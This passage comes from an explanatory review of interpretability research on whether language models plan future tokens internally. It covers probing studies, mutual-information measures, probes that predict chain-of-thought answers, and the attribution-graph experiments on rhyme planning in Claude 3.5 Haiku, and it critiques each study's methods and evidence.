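Wu and colleagues also estimated how much this preparation worsens next-token prediction. They trained a second model only to predict the next token, using activations from a frozen, ordinary GPT-2 for the earlier positions. The second model's loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model. GPT-2 therefore seems to give up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones, as one would expect if most of its look-ahead comes from breadcrumbs.

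Arithmetic gave a very different result. Wu and colleagues trained models with GPT-2's design to multiply numbers of up to eight digits, and counted an answer as correct only if every digit was right. Ordinary and myopic models were both nearly perfect when one of the numbers had three digits or fewer. When the first number had four digits and the second had eight, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%. With the eight-digit number first, they were right 51% and 41% of the time, respectively.

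Wu and colleagues then added extra zeros to the inputs. The zeros carry no information, but each one gives the model another forward pass before it answers. With numbers of up to five digits, padding to ten places instead of five improved the ordinary model, which reached 99% on the hardest problems. The myopic model fell from 39% to 5%. They think ordinary training teaches the model to use the extra passes to prepare the answer. Myopic training doesn't reward this, and the longer input makes the relevant digits harder to find.

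Wu and colleagues found that myopic training hurt performance more in larger versions of Pythia, a series of open models. This trend began at 70 million parameters and continued up to 2.8 billion, the largest version they tested. The experiment may understate pre-caching because all the models began with ordinary pretraining, and myopic training may not have undone all the behavior they had already learned. The training passages were also only 64 tokens long, so the experiment could not measure any benefit from preparing further ahead than that.

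Later tokens also have a limited effect on ordinary training. Wu and colleagues split the gradient of the 410-million-parameter Pythia model into a part that improves the next prediction and a part that improves later ones. The next-prediction part was larger throughout training.

### Measuring shared information without a probe

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, avoid probes because a probe's score mixes what the activations contain with what the probe can learn. They measure how much a model's activations before it starts writing have in common with its activations later on. Activations are too large to compare directly, so they train a network to compress each set of activations into one of a fixed number of codes. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

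$$I(Z_A; Z_B) = \sum_{a}\sum_{b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here Z<sub>A</sub> is the code for the early activations, Z<sub>B</sub> is the code for later activations, p(a) and p(b) are the frequencies of the individual codes, and p(a, b) is the frequency of the pair. The result is zero if the two codes are independent and is higher the better one code predicts the other. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each result by the largest in the same experiment, so the highest score is always 1.

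The early code comes from the activations at every position of the prompt in every layer except the last. The later code comes from the last-layer activation that the model uses to choose a particular token. On artificial data with known mutual information, the method ranked the cases correctly whether few or many codes were allowed.

They then trained small models, using the smallest GPT-3 design, on two tasks. The first was to continue sentences in an artificial grammar, where nearby tokens largely determine what can come next. The shared information was highest for the first generated token and fell to about a fifth of that level within ten tokens. A larger model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline.

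The second task was to find a path through a graph. The prompt lists the connections between numbered nodes in random order, and the model has to write a route from node 1 to node 2. On short routes, with two nodes between the start and the goal, the early activations shared more information with the second node in between than with the first. On longer routes, with four nodes in between, the shared information stayed fairly high for the later nodes. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the models may work backwards from the goal. They also note that a simpler explanation for the short routes is that the connections leave less uncertainty about the node next to the goal.

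Each graph had two correct routes, so the researchers could also test whether a model retains information about the one it does not take. For graphs the model solved, they measured how much information the early activations shared with the unused correct route and divided it by the same measure for a decoy route that never reaches the goal. With ordinary next-token training, the ratio was 7.60 for short routes and 1.45 for long ones. The routes shared only the start node and, for the two correct ones, the goal, so overlap between them cannot explain the difference.

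A ratio above 1 indicates that the model's early computation distinguishes routes that reach the goal from those that do not. It does not show that the model weighed one correct route against the other, because a model that only marked every node connected to the goal would also produce a high ratio.

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues warn that their scores are useful only for comparisons within one experiment and are not a direct measure of planning. The number of codes caps the mutual information, so with 64 codes for the later activation, it cannot exceed six bits. Compression also discards most of the detail. For short routes, it reduced about 590,000 numbers to one of 256 codes, and the numbers rebuilt from the code had an average error equal to 75% of the size of the originals. Even comparing 7.60 with 1.45 is risky, because the researchers encoded the routes differently in the two tasks.

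Using mutual information removes the need for a flexible probe, but the problems of predictable text and unused information remain. The early activations cover the whole prompt, including the list of connections, so some of the information they share with later activations may come directly from the prompt. Mutual information also measures association, so it cannot show that the early activations caused the later choices. Still, the contrast between the two tasks suggests, as the multiplication results do, that how far ahead a model computes depends on what the task requires.

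### How the training objective affects look-ahead

Bachmann and Nagarajan argue in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) that next-token training does not always teach a model to look ahead, even when the task requires it. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite the paper in support of their backwards explanation. The paper's main example is a graph in which several paths lead away from a start node and only one reaches the goal. Only the first step requires the model to look ahead, because after that it can follow the only connection available at each node.

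During training, the model sees the correct previous steps when it predicts each new one. It soon learns to follow connections, which is enough to predict every step but the first. To predict the first step, it would have to trace the whole path internally, and the later steps no longer help it learn to do this. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's experiments, models trained this way ended up guessing the first step. They learned the task easily when they had to write the path in reverse, because there is only one way back from the goal.

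This complicates the account of pre-caching, because losses on later tokens do little to train the model to work something out in advance when the training text already supplies it.

One possible remedy is multi-token prediction, in which the model also has to predict tokens further ahead. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues added output layers during training so that the models predicted the next four tokens in the grammar task and the next two in path-finding. The trained models still generated their answers one token at a time.

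The effect on look-ahead was small. In the grammar task, shared information fell slightly more slowly over the first ten tokens. On long routes, this information was spread a little more evenly across the steps. For the unused correct route, the ratio fell from 7.60 to 6.29 on short routes and rose from 1.45 to 1.82 on long ones. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of training showed no consistent difference.

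Accuracy differed much more. Models trained on the next token alone solved 92% of the short routes and 60% of the long ones, while those trained on several tokens solved 88% and 85%. The 60% looks much like the failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan describe. In the long task, two of the three full-length routes from the start are correct, and the start may also have a dead-end branch. A model that picked its first step at random and then followed the route without error would therefore succeed between half and two-thirds of the time. The 60% falls within that range and the 85% is well above it, though this doesn't prove that the next-token models were guessing. If they were, next-token training had failed to teach the step that most needed look-ahead, even though the early activations still shared a good deal of information with the later steps.

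## Reading a response's content, length and final answer before it is written

A model could determine the subject of its next paragraph, or the answer it will eventually give, before it determines any of the words. Probes that predict single tokens would mostly miss this. Several groups have therefore tried to read more than single tokens from activations, such as a whole paragraph, the length of a response or the final answer of a chain of thought.

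### The next paragraph

Pochinkov and colleagues tried to reconstruct a paragraph from the activations at the paragraph break just before it. They had Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, write a million texts containing about ten million paragraphs. They also built two decoders, called ParaScopes.

Continuation ParaScope needs no training and works like the transplants in *Future Lens*. A fresh copy of the model receives a prompt containing only a paragraph break and continues from the saved activations for up to 128 tokens. The copy has no access to the original text, so if it writes about the right subject, that subject must have come from the transplanted activations. It is less certain that the details came from them too. *Patchscopes* (2024), which describes the general method, warns that the computation after the transplant can add information that the activations did not hold.

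The other decoder, TAE ParaScope, uses SONAR, an existing text autoencoder that compresses a text into a vector of 1,024 numbers and can decode such a vector back into text. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map on 100,000 examples to predict the coming paragraph's SONAR vector from the activations at the break. SONAR then decoded the predicted vector into text.

In one example, the real paragraph described a poetry conference in Toronto in 2015. TAE ParaScope generated text about a poetry conference in Cologne in 2019, and Continuation ParaScope generated a conference announcement with blanks for the year, place and field. In another example, the real paragraph was about migraine triggers. TAE ParaScope produced repetitive text about preventing migraine symptoms, and Continuation ParaScope produced text about sleep schedules.

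The researchers scored each decoded paragraph by converting it and the real paragraph into vectors with a text-embedding model and measuring their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. They also had GPT-4o mini grade how well the subject and details matched. For comparison, they had Llama write from an empty prompt, from an empty prompt plus the first few tokens of the real paragraph, and from the full preceding text.

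| Source of the paragraph | Cosine similarity | Related subject or closer | At least minimal shared detail | At least moderate shared detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty prompt | 0.20 | 4% | – | – |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 52% | 15% |
| First five tokens | 0.50 | – | 55% | 17% |
| First ten tokens | – | 51% | – | – |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 57% | 3% |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | – | 79% |

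Pochinkov and colleagues conclude that the activations hold about as much information as five tokens of the coming paragraph, or five to ten by their more generous estimate. These figures measure an amount of information, not a look-ahead distance. A decoder given only the document's topic, such as migraines, would do well on subject and badly on detail, as TAE ParaScope does. The five-token baseline isn't given the rest of the document, so a fairer comparison would be a simple predictor that receives the preceding text, like the ones Jung and colleagues used for stories.

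The same problem affects the attempt to decode a whole document. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map from the activations at the end of the prompt to the SONAR vector of an outline, which a larger Llama model had written from the finished text. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal detail in only 24%. Each prompt gave the title and topics of the document to be written, so the decoded subject could have come from the prompt. The decoded outlines were also poor. For a text on *Homo floresiensis*, an extinct human species about three and a half feet tall, the outline began with the discovery of small dinosaurs.

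The researchers also tested when the next subject becomes readable. Using Gemma 2 9B, they applied Continuation ParaScope to each of the ten tokens on either side of a paragraph break where the subject changed. Averaged over 20 pairs of subjects, similarity to the second subject was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. They describe this as planning just in time.

But an activation from the middle of a sentence will usually make the copy finish that sentence, whether or not the model has stored something about the next paragraph. When Pochinkov and colleagues replaced a token five positions before the real paragraph break with a break, similarity to the second subject at that position was 0.45. The results varied widely between tokens, and they say only that a break can trigger the next subject in some cases. In those cases, the model could evidently have found the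 subject earlier but did not need it until it reached a break.

### Properties of the whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, asked how much of a response can be predicted from the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. They let the model respond, recorded one property of the response, and trained a probe with a single hidden layer to predict that property. They studied six:

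- the number of tokens in the response
- the number of steps in the solution to a maths problem
- which animal the model introduces when it continues a story
- which option it chooses after explaining a multiple-choice question
- whether its answer to a hard question is correct
- whether its verdict on a factual statement matches the truth

The main experiments used four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters and their base versions, which had only been pretrained. Probes predicted all six properties better than chance. For length and number of steps, the predictions correlated strongly with the real values in the chat models and more weakly in the base models. Most probes also worked on prompts from a different dataset, though less accurately. In tests on length and story animals with models of up to 72 billion parameters, probes predicted better on larger models than on smaller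 ones of the same family, but this trend did not hold across families.

Dong and colleagues treat better-than-chance prediction as evidence that the model has planned its response, but much of that accuracy could come from information in the prompt. A request for an essay leads to a longer response than a request for a date, and a problem with many quantities usually needs more steps. Dong and colleagues reply that the response's properties become readable gradually from layer to layer, which suggests that the model computes them rather than merely passing on correlations in the input. But working out what kind of request it has received would also take the model several layers.

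Dong and colleagues also asked the models to estimate the length of their responses in tokens. The pretrained models' estimates barely correlated with the actual lengths. The chat models' estimates were only slightly better, and still far worse than the probes' predictions. Dong and colleagues infer that the activations contain more information about the coming response than the models can report. The comparison is a little unfair, because the probes were trained on many examples of prompts and token counts.

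Another experiment used probes to track two of the properties, the animal and the correctness of an answer, through the response. Probe accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Dong and colleagues suggest that the model begins with a global plan, turns to local word choice, and returns to the plan as the text makes the outcome clear. But they trained these probes at the end of the prompt. If the model represents the same information differently halfway through a sentence, accuracy would fall even if the plan had not weakened.

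### Does the animal depend on the activation?

Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added the causal test that Dong and colleagues had left for future work. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. They kept only the four most common animals and trained a probe to predict the animal from the activations at the last token of the prompt. On Llama 3 8B, which was also in the original experiment, the probe's F1 score was 0.6 to 0.7 in every layer but the first. Guessing would give 0.25 if the four animals were equally common. On Qwen3 models, the score ranged from below 0.5 to about 0.6.

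They then paired each prompt with one that had led to a different animal, and replaced the activations at the first prompt's last token with those from the second, in all layers at once. Whatever the probe had read at that position now came from the second prompt. If the model had used this information to choose the animal, the animal should have changed to match. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases for every model, and in most cases the original animal still appeared.

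Hanna and Ameisen add that the text before the animal is seldom specific to it. In one of their examples, "a small, curious fox darted into the garage", almost any small animal would fit. So even if the model had chosen "fox" in advance, this would not have met their second condition, which is that the planned word should shape its context.

The experiment shows that a probe can predict an animal well from an activation that has little effect on which animal appears. Probably, the first sentence of the story makes some animals more likely, and the model works this out again when it needs the word. But a plan stored at earlier positions in the prompt would also have survived the replacement. Hanna and Ameisen partly concede this when they note that several features might have to change together. They tested only one of the six properties, and the effect was larger in Llama 3 8B than in the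 Qwen models. Nobody has yet shown in this way whether a model uses the response length or number of steps that a probe predicts from its prompt.

### The answer at the end of a chain of thought

With a reasoning model, the obvious larger target is the final answer, which may come thousands of tokens after the question. Xu and colleagues built a probe called Tele-Lens to follow it through the whole chain of thought. The probe takes an activation h and computes

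$$\hat{p} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(L\,B\,\mathrm{GeLU}(A\,(h + e_k))\big)$$

The matrix A compresses the activation to 256 numbers, GeLU is a fixed nonlinear function, and B expands the result to the activation's original size. L is the model's own final matrix, which stays frozen. The learned vector e<sub>k</sub> specifies which of the next eight tokens the probe predicts. Xu and colleagues leave out e<sub>k</sub> when predicting the final answer. For the length of the chain, they replace L with a layer that outputs a single number.

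They used 12 tasks of three kinds. Three tasks require an explicit procedure:

- **Parity:** deciding whether a given digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence.
- **Cycle:** deciding whether a list of links connects two points.
- **Subsum:** finding the last digit of the largest sum obtainable from a list without using neighbouring numbers.

Five more were sets of maths and logic problems, and the remaining four tested knowledge and reading comprehension. Every task needed a small set of possible answers, so the maths problems were converted to multiple-choice questions, with wrong options written by GPT-4.1.

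The two models were Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, and the seven-billion-parameter model that Xu and colleagues had trained by reinforcement learning on these tasks. The smaller model solved 98% of the parity problems, compared with 81% for Qwen3-32B, and its chains of thought were about an eighth as long on average. Xu and colleagues expected such short, regular reasoning to be the easiest to plan, and they treat this model's results as an upper limit.

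The parity task gives the clearest result because the chain of thought goes through the digits one at a time. The table shows how much probability the probe gave to the final answer at the end of the count:

| Position in the chain of thought | 7B model trained on the tasks | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| After counting the third-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| After counting the second-to-last digit | 0.51 | 0.51 |
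| After counting the last digit | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Highest value after that | 0.99 | 0.97 |

With one digit left to count, the probe still did no better than chance. The model had its running count and could look up the last digit in the question, so it was one step from the answer, but the probe found no sign that it had taken that step. When the probe does succeed, the model may already have written the final count, which determines the answer. In an example chain from Qwen3-32B, the model writes "count = 9" at the last digit, and 9 is odd. Similarly, in the cycle task, the probe could not read the answer until the chain had traced a complete path or loop.

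Xu and colleagues found little more foresight about the reasoning itself. They counted a prediction of a later token as correct if the right token was among the probe's top five. For the 7B model, accuracy was above 50% only for the next two tokens. It declined less with distance on tasks such as parity, where each line of the chain repeats the same pattern. Accuracy was much lower for Qwen3-32B. Ma and Rui found a similar decline with distance when they used probes on ordinary text.

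The length probes reveal a shortcut that bears on Dong and colleagues' results. From the start of the chain, the probes predicted its total length well for parity and subsum but unreliably for most other tasks. In parity and subsum, the chain grows in proportion to the list of numbers, so a probe can succeed by using the length of the question. The predictions failed in the cycle task, where the chain's length depends on how far apart the two points are, which the model cannot determine without tracing the path. A probe that predicts the number of steps in a maths problem may likewise be using the size of the problem. Researchers can test this with problems whose length does not indicate the number of steps.

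### Studies that read the outcome early

Other researchers have read the outcome of a chain of thought much sooner. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) reports probes that combine information from many positions. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, these probes could read the final answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS, well before the reasoning began. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions, GPT-OSS's answer became readable only gradually. The same was true on MMLU for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1.

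Afzal, Chechik and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing Before Saying*, predicted success instead of the answer. They gave maths problems to Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B and trained a probe on the activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether the chain of thought would reach the right result. Half the test problems were ones the model got right, so guessing would give 50%. As a control, they trained BERT, an older language model that is good at classifying text, to make the same prediction from the words of the prompt. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

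| Model and problem set | Probe, before the first token | BERT, from the words alone | Probe, after the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, algebra (AQuA) | 60.0 | 53.5 | 69.4 |
| Llama, olympiad | 76.4 | 69.1 | 75.9 |
| Llama, school exams | 69.1 | 66.2 | 70.9 |
| Mistral, algebra (AQuA) | 64.7 | 60.1 | 80.2 |
| Mistral, olympiad | 71.8 | 68.8 | 75.9 |
| Mistral, school exams | 67.1 | 65.5 | 71.4 |

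The probe always did better than BERT, but BERT achieved most of the same improvement over guessing from the text of the problem alone. On the olympiad problems, the Llama probe beat a coin toss by 26 points and BERT beat it by 19. With about 1,000 test problems in each set, the smallest gaps between the probe and BERT could be due to chance. A stronger text model than BERT might close the other gaps, since Llama and Mistral are much better than BERT at processing maths problems.

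Predicting success is also easier than predicting an answer. A student can often tell from a question that they will get it wrong, without knowing what they will write. The probe may have detected how hard the problem was for the model, which requires no plan. When Afzal and colleagues cut chains of thought short and asked for an answer, the models did slightly better than with no reasoning and worse than with the full chain. So even where the probe predicted early on that a chain would succeed, the later steps still helped the model reach the correct answer.

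*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) cites work in which a model's activations showed whether its answer would be correct before it had finished reasoning, so developers could stop the chain early with little or no loss. The paper concludes from this and other evidence that activations often carry a decisive part of the computation before it appears in the text. This is hard to reconcile with the parity task, where the activations revealed nothing until the last digit.

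### A rough guess and a worked-out answer

Xu and colleagues propose that the two sets of results come from different kinds of questions. When the model can answer a question in one step, its early activations hold a rough guess at the answer. When a question needs several dependent steps, the model has no precise answer in advance and gets one only by writing the steps out. In the same models, the accuracy of their probes rose early on MMLU and commonsense questions but not on parity.

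The accuracy of Qwen3-32B with and without a chain of thought supports this explanation:

| Task | Guessing | Direct answer | With a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 50% | 46.8% | 80.9% |
| Cycle | 50% | 45.4% | 96.6% |
| Common sense (CSQA) | 20% | 77.6% | 82.3% |
| Knowledge (MMLU) | 25% | 78.8% | 91.4% |

On common-sense questions, the model gets most answers right without reasoning, so a probe that detects its first guess will usually predict its final answer too. On parity, the model's first guess is too unreliable to predict the final answer. On almost all tasks, the early probes were less accurate than the model's direct answers, which Xu and colleagues regard as strong evidence that the early signal does not come from a precise plan. The inference is weaker than they suggest, because a probe may fail to decode a precise plan accurately even when the model has one. Still,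 a quick guess would be enough to explain the early signal.

They also made the model answer immediately if the answer probe was confident enough after the first five tokens of a chain. With a strict threshold, Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16% of the common-sense questions, 12% of MMLU, about 1% of GPQA and none of the parity problems. Average accuracy fell by 0.03 percentage points. The probe could therefore distinguish questions that needed written reasoning from those that did not.

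Whether a question is easy depends on the model. This would explain why the answers to MMLU were readable at once in DeepSeek-R1 but only gradually in the small model trained to imitate it. Stronger models can presumably answer more questions in one step, so early answers should be readable on more tasks in the models of late 2026 than in Qwen3-32B. That would not necessarily mean that they plan their reasoning further ahead. Qwen3-32B's chains on common-sense questions run to about 2,000 characters, so a correct early reading spans several hundred tokens. This is a far longer look-ahead distance than any found on parity, even though common-sense questions are where the model has the least need to plan.

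### Telling the answer from the next word

An answer probe can also succeed because the model is about to write the answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this with artificial puzzles in which the model reasons about several named candidates and ends by choosing one. In Qwen3.5-4B, their probe for the final answer did no better than guessing (18% accuracy) 16 tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion. Accuracy rose to 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after the model had written the answer.

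To separate the two explanations, they looked at places where the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. At the token before the name, they trained one probe to predict the next candidate M and another to predict the final answer F. They compared each with guessing:

$$\Delta = \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(M) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K-1}\Big] - \Big[\mathrm{Acc}(F) - \mathbb{E}\tfrac{1}{K}\Big]$$

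Here K is the number of candidates, and E is the average over puzzles. The chance level for M is higher because M is never the right answer, so a probe could become more accurate just by ruling M out. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 97% of the time against a chance level of 23%, while the probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time against a chance level of 19%. The gap was about 0.70, compared with 0.58 in Llama 3.1 8B. The activations contained the name that was about to appear and little or nothing about the final answer.

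The result did not hold when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU with a probe that drew on every earlier position in the model's reasoning. They could read both targets, but the final answer much more clearly than the next candidate. They changed the model, the task and the type of probe all at once, so they cannot tell which change reversed the order. One would expect this reversal if the model already has a guess on MMLU but none on the puzzles.

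Reading an answer also does not show that the model would use it. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* tests this causally by patching single activations from a chain of thought into a run in which the model had to answer directly. The patched run gave the right answer for 17% of the activations in Llama 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Some activations in a chain of thought can therefore make a direct answer succeed, although most cannot.

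### What a failed probe can show

A probe can fail for reasons unrelated to planning. The information may be spread over many positions or represented in a form the probe cannot learn, or the training may go wrong. Han and colleagues tried to repeat their puzzle experiment with the probe they had used on MMLU, but it did not learn to predict the next candidate reliably in either model, even though their simpler probe had predicted it almost perfectly just before the name appeared. They discarded the comparison because a probe's failure to train is not evidence that the information is missing.

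They also checked the sensitivity of the simpler probe by adding an artificial signal for the final answer to the activations. The probe detected the signal at a tenth of full strength. It can therefore detect some answer signals, but it could still miss the model's own representation of the answer, which might look nothing like the artificial one.

The parity result is more convincing than most failures to decode an answer. The probe was at chance before the last digit but gave the answer a probability above 0.9 straight after it, so the probe works and the model does represent the answer in a readable form at some point. Qwen3-32B also did no better than chance when it had to answer directly, which is a separate reason to think it had not computed the parity in advance. The probe could still have missed an early representation in some other form, because Tele-Lens uses the same weights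 at every position in a chain, and training it on activations from the whole chain favours the most common form of the answer.

The failure to decode detailed outlines from Llama 3.2 3B is weaker evidence that the model had none. Pochinkov and colleagues used a linear map at a single position, and its output sometimes repeated the same phrase over and over. They lean towards the view that the model had no detailed outline, citing the sudden change of subject at paragraph breaks in Gemma. But that test used a different model and covered a range of ten tokens, so it is little evidence of whether Llama had formed an outline of the whole document when it finished reading the prompt.

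## Changing a planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A probe can predict a model's next subject from an activation that has little effect on what the model then writes. In their study of rhyme, Lindsey and colleagues tested for an effect directly. They traced a single word back to activations at the end of the previous line, and when they changed those activations, the whole next line changed. Hanna and Ameisen call the study unique among earlier work on unwritten planning because its evidence is causal, and they based their own definition on it. Ameisen worked on both papers.

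The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They asked it for a rhyming couplet and supplied "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," as the first line. Choosing the most likely token at each step, Haiku wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The last word has to rhyme with "grab it" and make sense in a story about a carrot. The model could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to its ending and then picking a word that met both requirements, or it could plan, having one or more endings ready before it began the line and writing towards one of them. The researchers expected improvisation and, according to Anthropic, had set out to show that the model did not plan.

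### Tracing "rabbit" back to the line break

Their main tool was the attribution graph, a map of the features that influenced one output token and of how strongly they influenced each other. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, explain how to build one. They begin with a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the model's activations at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder's estimate of the MLP output at layer ℓ is

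$$\hat{y}^{\,\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\,\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here a<sup>ℓ′</sup> lists the strengths of the features at layer ℓ′, and the matrix W turns them into a contribution to layer ℓ. A single feature can therefore represent a step that the model repeats over several layers, which simplifies the graph.

For a given prompt, the researchers replace the model's MLPs with these features. The transcoder's estimates are imperfect, so they add the missing part back as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also freeze the attention patterns, meaning how much each position draws on each earlier one, at the values from the original model. The replacement then gives the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct influence of a source feature s on a target feature t is a simple product:

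$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The strength of the source s is a<sub>s</sub>, and w<sub>s→t</sub> is the combined weight of all direct routes from s to t. A "rabbit" feature with a strength of 4 and a combined weight of 0.5 would add 2 to the target's input. The sum of these contributions determines whether the target becomes active.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. A program removes the least influential parts, typically leaving a tenth of the nodes and losing about 20% of the explained behaviour. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

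For the couplet, the researchers started from the output "rabbit" and worked backwards. Much of the influence on this output came from the newline token between the two lines. Features at "it", the last word of the first line, activated features for rhyming with "eet", "it" or "et". These in turn activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". At the last position before the rhyme, the features for these words strengthened other features that make the model write "rabbit". The graph also contained features for words with an "ab" sound, such as "grab".

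Features for complete candidate words were active before the second line began. If the model had improvised, the graph should have shown sound and meaning being combined only at the end of that line.

These features are not specific to planning. The "green" feature, which the researchers used in later tests, responds to the word in many kinds of text, even when it is misspelled. Someone monitoring the model could not tell from an active "rabbit" feature alone whether the model was planning to write the word or had just read it. In the couplet, the model could not have just read "rabbit" because the word does not appear in the prompt.

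### Changing the ending

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested its predictions on Haiku itself. They suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline by setting them to a negative multiple of their original strength. Haiku then wrote a sensible line ending in "habit" instead.

The feature for "habit" was already active at the newline, and Haiku ended the line with "habit" when the researchers suppressed the preferred word. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was considering several endings. The experiment shows that Haiku had an alternative available, but not that it compared the two words, since both features could have become active only because both words rhyme with "grab it".

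Next, the researchers injected the feature for "green", which they had found in another poem. Haiku wrote a line that made sense and ended in "green", although the couplet no longer rhymed. The first line was still in the prompt, so the model could have worked out the rhyme again when it reached the end of the second. It used the injected word instead, which suggests that the activations at the newline largely determine the ending. Changing the features for the rhyming sound also affected the probability of the last word.

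To test whether the position mattered, they then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token after another, each time measuring the probability that the line would end in a different word. The intervention worked only at the newline.

This result helps to rule out the trivial explanation that the "green" feature simply raises the probability that the model's next word is "green". If that were so, the intervention should have worked best immediately before the last word, but it had no effect there. A single effective position is not enough to show planning, however. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) injected randomly chosen features into small open models, and these features also usually had their greatest effect at one position, the last token of the prompt. The Haiku result is informative because the effective position came a whole line before the rhyme.

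The comparison between positions was also slightly uneven. The "rabbit" and "habit" features were active only at the newline, so there was nothing to suppress at the other positions. However, the injection of "green" was the same at every position, and it failed everywhere except the newline.

### Changing the words before the rhyme

The evidence so far is mostly for forward planning. To test whether the planned word also affected the words in between, Lindsey and colleagues built a second graph, for the word "like" in "like a starving rabbit". The "rabbit" features at the newline appeared in this graph too, where they activated features for comparisons. Those features normally respond just before phrases such as "like a", and here they made "like" more probable.

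When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model replaced "like" with wording that suited "habit". The planned word had therefore helped determine a word three places before it. This is backward planning in Hanna and Ameisen's sense.

The researchers also repeated their earlier interventions while letting the model rewrite the entire line, with 500 samples for each experiment. The line's structure changed to lead up to the new last word.

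For a broader test, they took a random sample of 25 poems and injected "rabbit" or "green" into each. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. The table shows the successful examples that they published:

| Subject of the first line | Original last word | With "rabbit" injected | With "green" injected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonlight | night | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit. | Upon the meadow's verdant green. |
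| Rain | all | Soft and slow like a timid hare. | And all the world is wet and green. |
| Boxes of books | might | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit. | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green. |
| A bot named Claude | flawed | Who loved to chat like a rabbit. | who tried to be helpful and green. |

Three of the four "rabbit" lines contain a comparison with "like a", which the graph linked to "rabbit" in the original couplet. Three of the four "green" lines put another adjective and "and" before the last word. These constructions leave room for the right kind of word, a noun after "like a" and an adjective after "and". Some lines make strained sense, such as the one about a bot that chats like a rabbit, but the lines do not read as if the model had written them for another ending and then attached the injected word.

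Another possibility is that the injection merely changes the subject, so that the model writes about rabbits and mentions one sooner or later. The published lines stay on the injected subject, and "hop and bounce" could result from that. But a change of subject would not explain why the word appears only at the end of the line. In Jacopin's small models, a similar injection at the line break usually made the word appear at the start of the new line.

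Lindsey and colleagues list the line ending in "hare" as a success, although "hare" is not the injected word. The line suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word, but its inclusion also leaves some doubt about how they counted successes. If they generated one line for each combination of poem and word, 70% is 35 lines out of 50, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

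### Objections and replies

The 70% measures how often Haiku writes towards an ending that the researchers supplied, not the proportion of poems it plans. The best indication of how often it plans without intervention is that the researchers found features for planned words in about half the poems they investigated, though they do not give the number of poems. In the other half, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned.

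Some of the most striking results come from very few prompts. Jacopin points out that the test at different positions used a single poem, so nobody knows how often the newline is the only effective position. One reason for the small numbers is the time the analysis takes. Anthropic says people need a few hours to understand a graph, even for a prompt of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues present their examples as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts and say that their selection is biased towards cases where the method worked. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring the effects of the interventions, so they could not adjust the labels to fit the results.

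Nobody outside Anthropic can check the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku itself, because the company has not released the model's weights or the transcoder. Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, therefore calls the finding a single-lab observation until others reproduce it on independently trained models. Attempts on open models have had mixed results.

The transcoder also misses part of what Haiku computes. Ameisen and colleagues report a normalised error of 21.7% in its reconstruction of the MLP outputs. Because the attention patterns are frozen, the graph can show that information about "rabbit" travelled from the newline to the end of the next line, but not why attention retrieved it from there. Even a replacement that gives the right output may compute it differently from Haiku. In tests on a smaller research model, Ameisen and colleagues found that a change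 had fairly similar effects on the replacement and the original one layer later, but that the differences grew considerably over further layers.

They address these problems by relying on interventions in the original model. The interventions provide good evidence about the last word and the structure of the line, which anyone can read in the output, but weaker evidence about the individual links in the graph. As Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge, their way of intervening almost guarantees that one feature will have the predicted direct effect on the next, so only the effects further along the chain are a real test.

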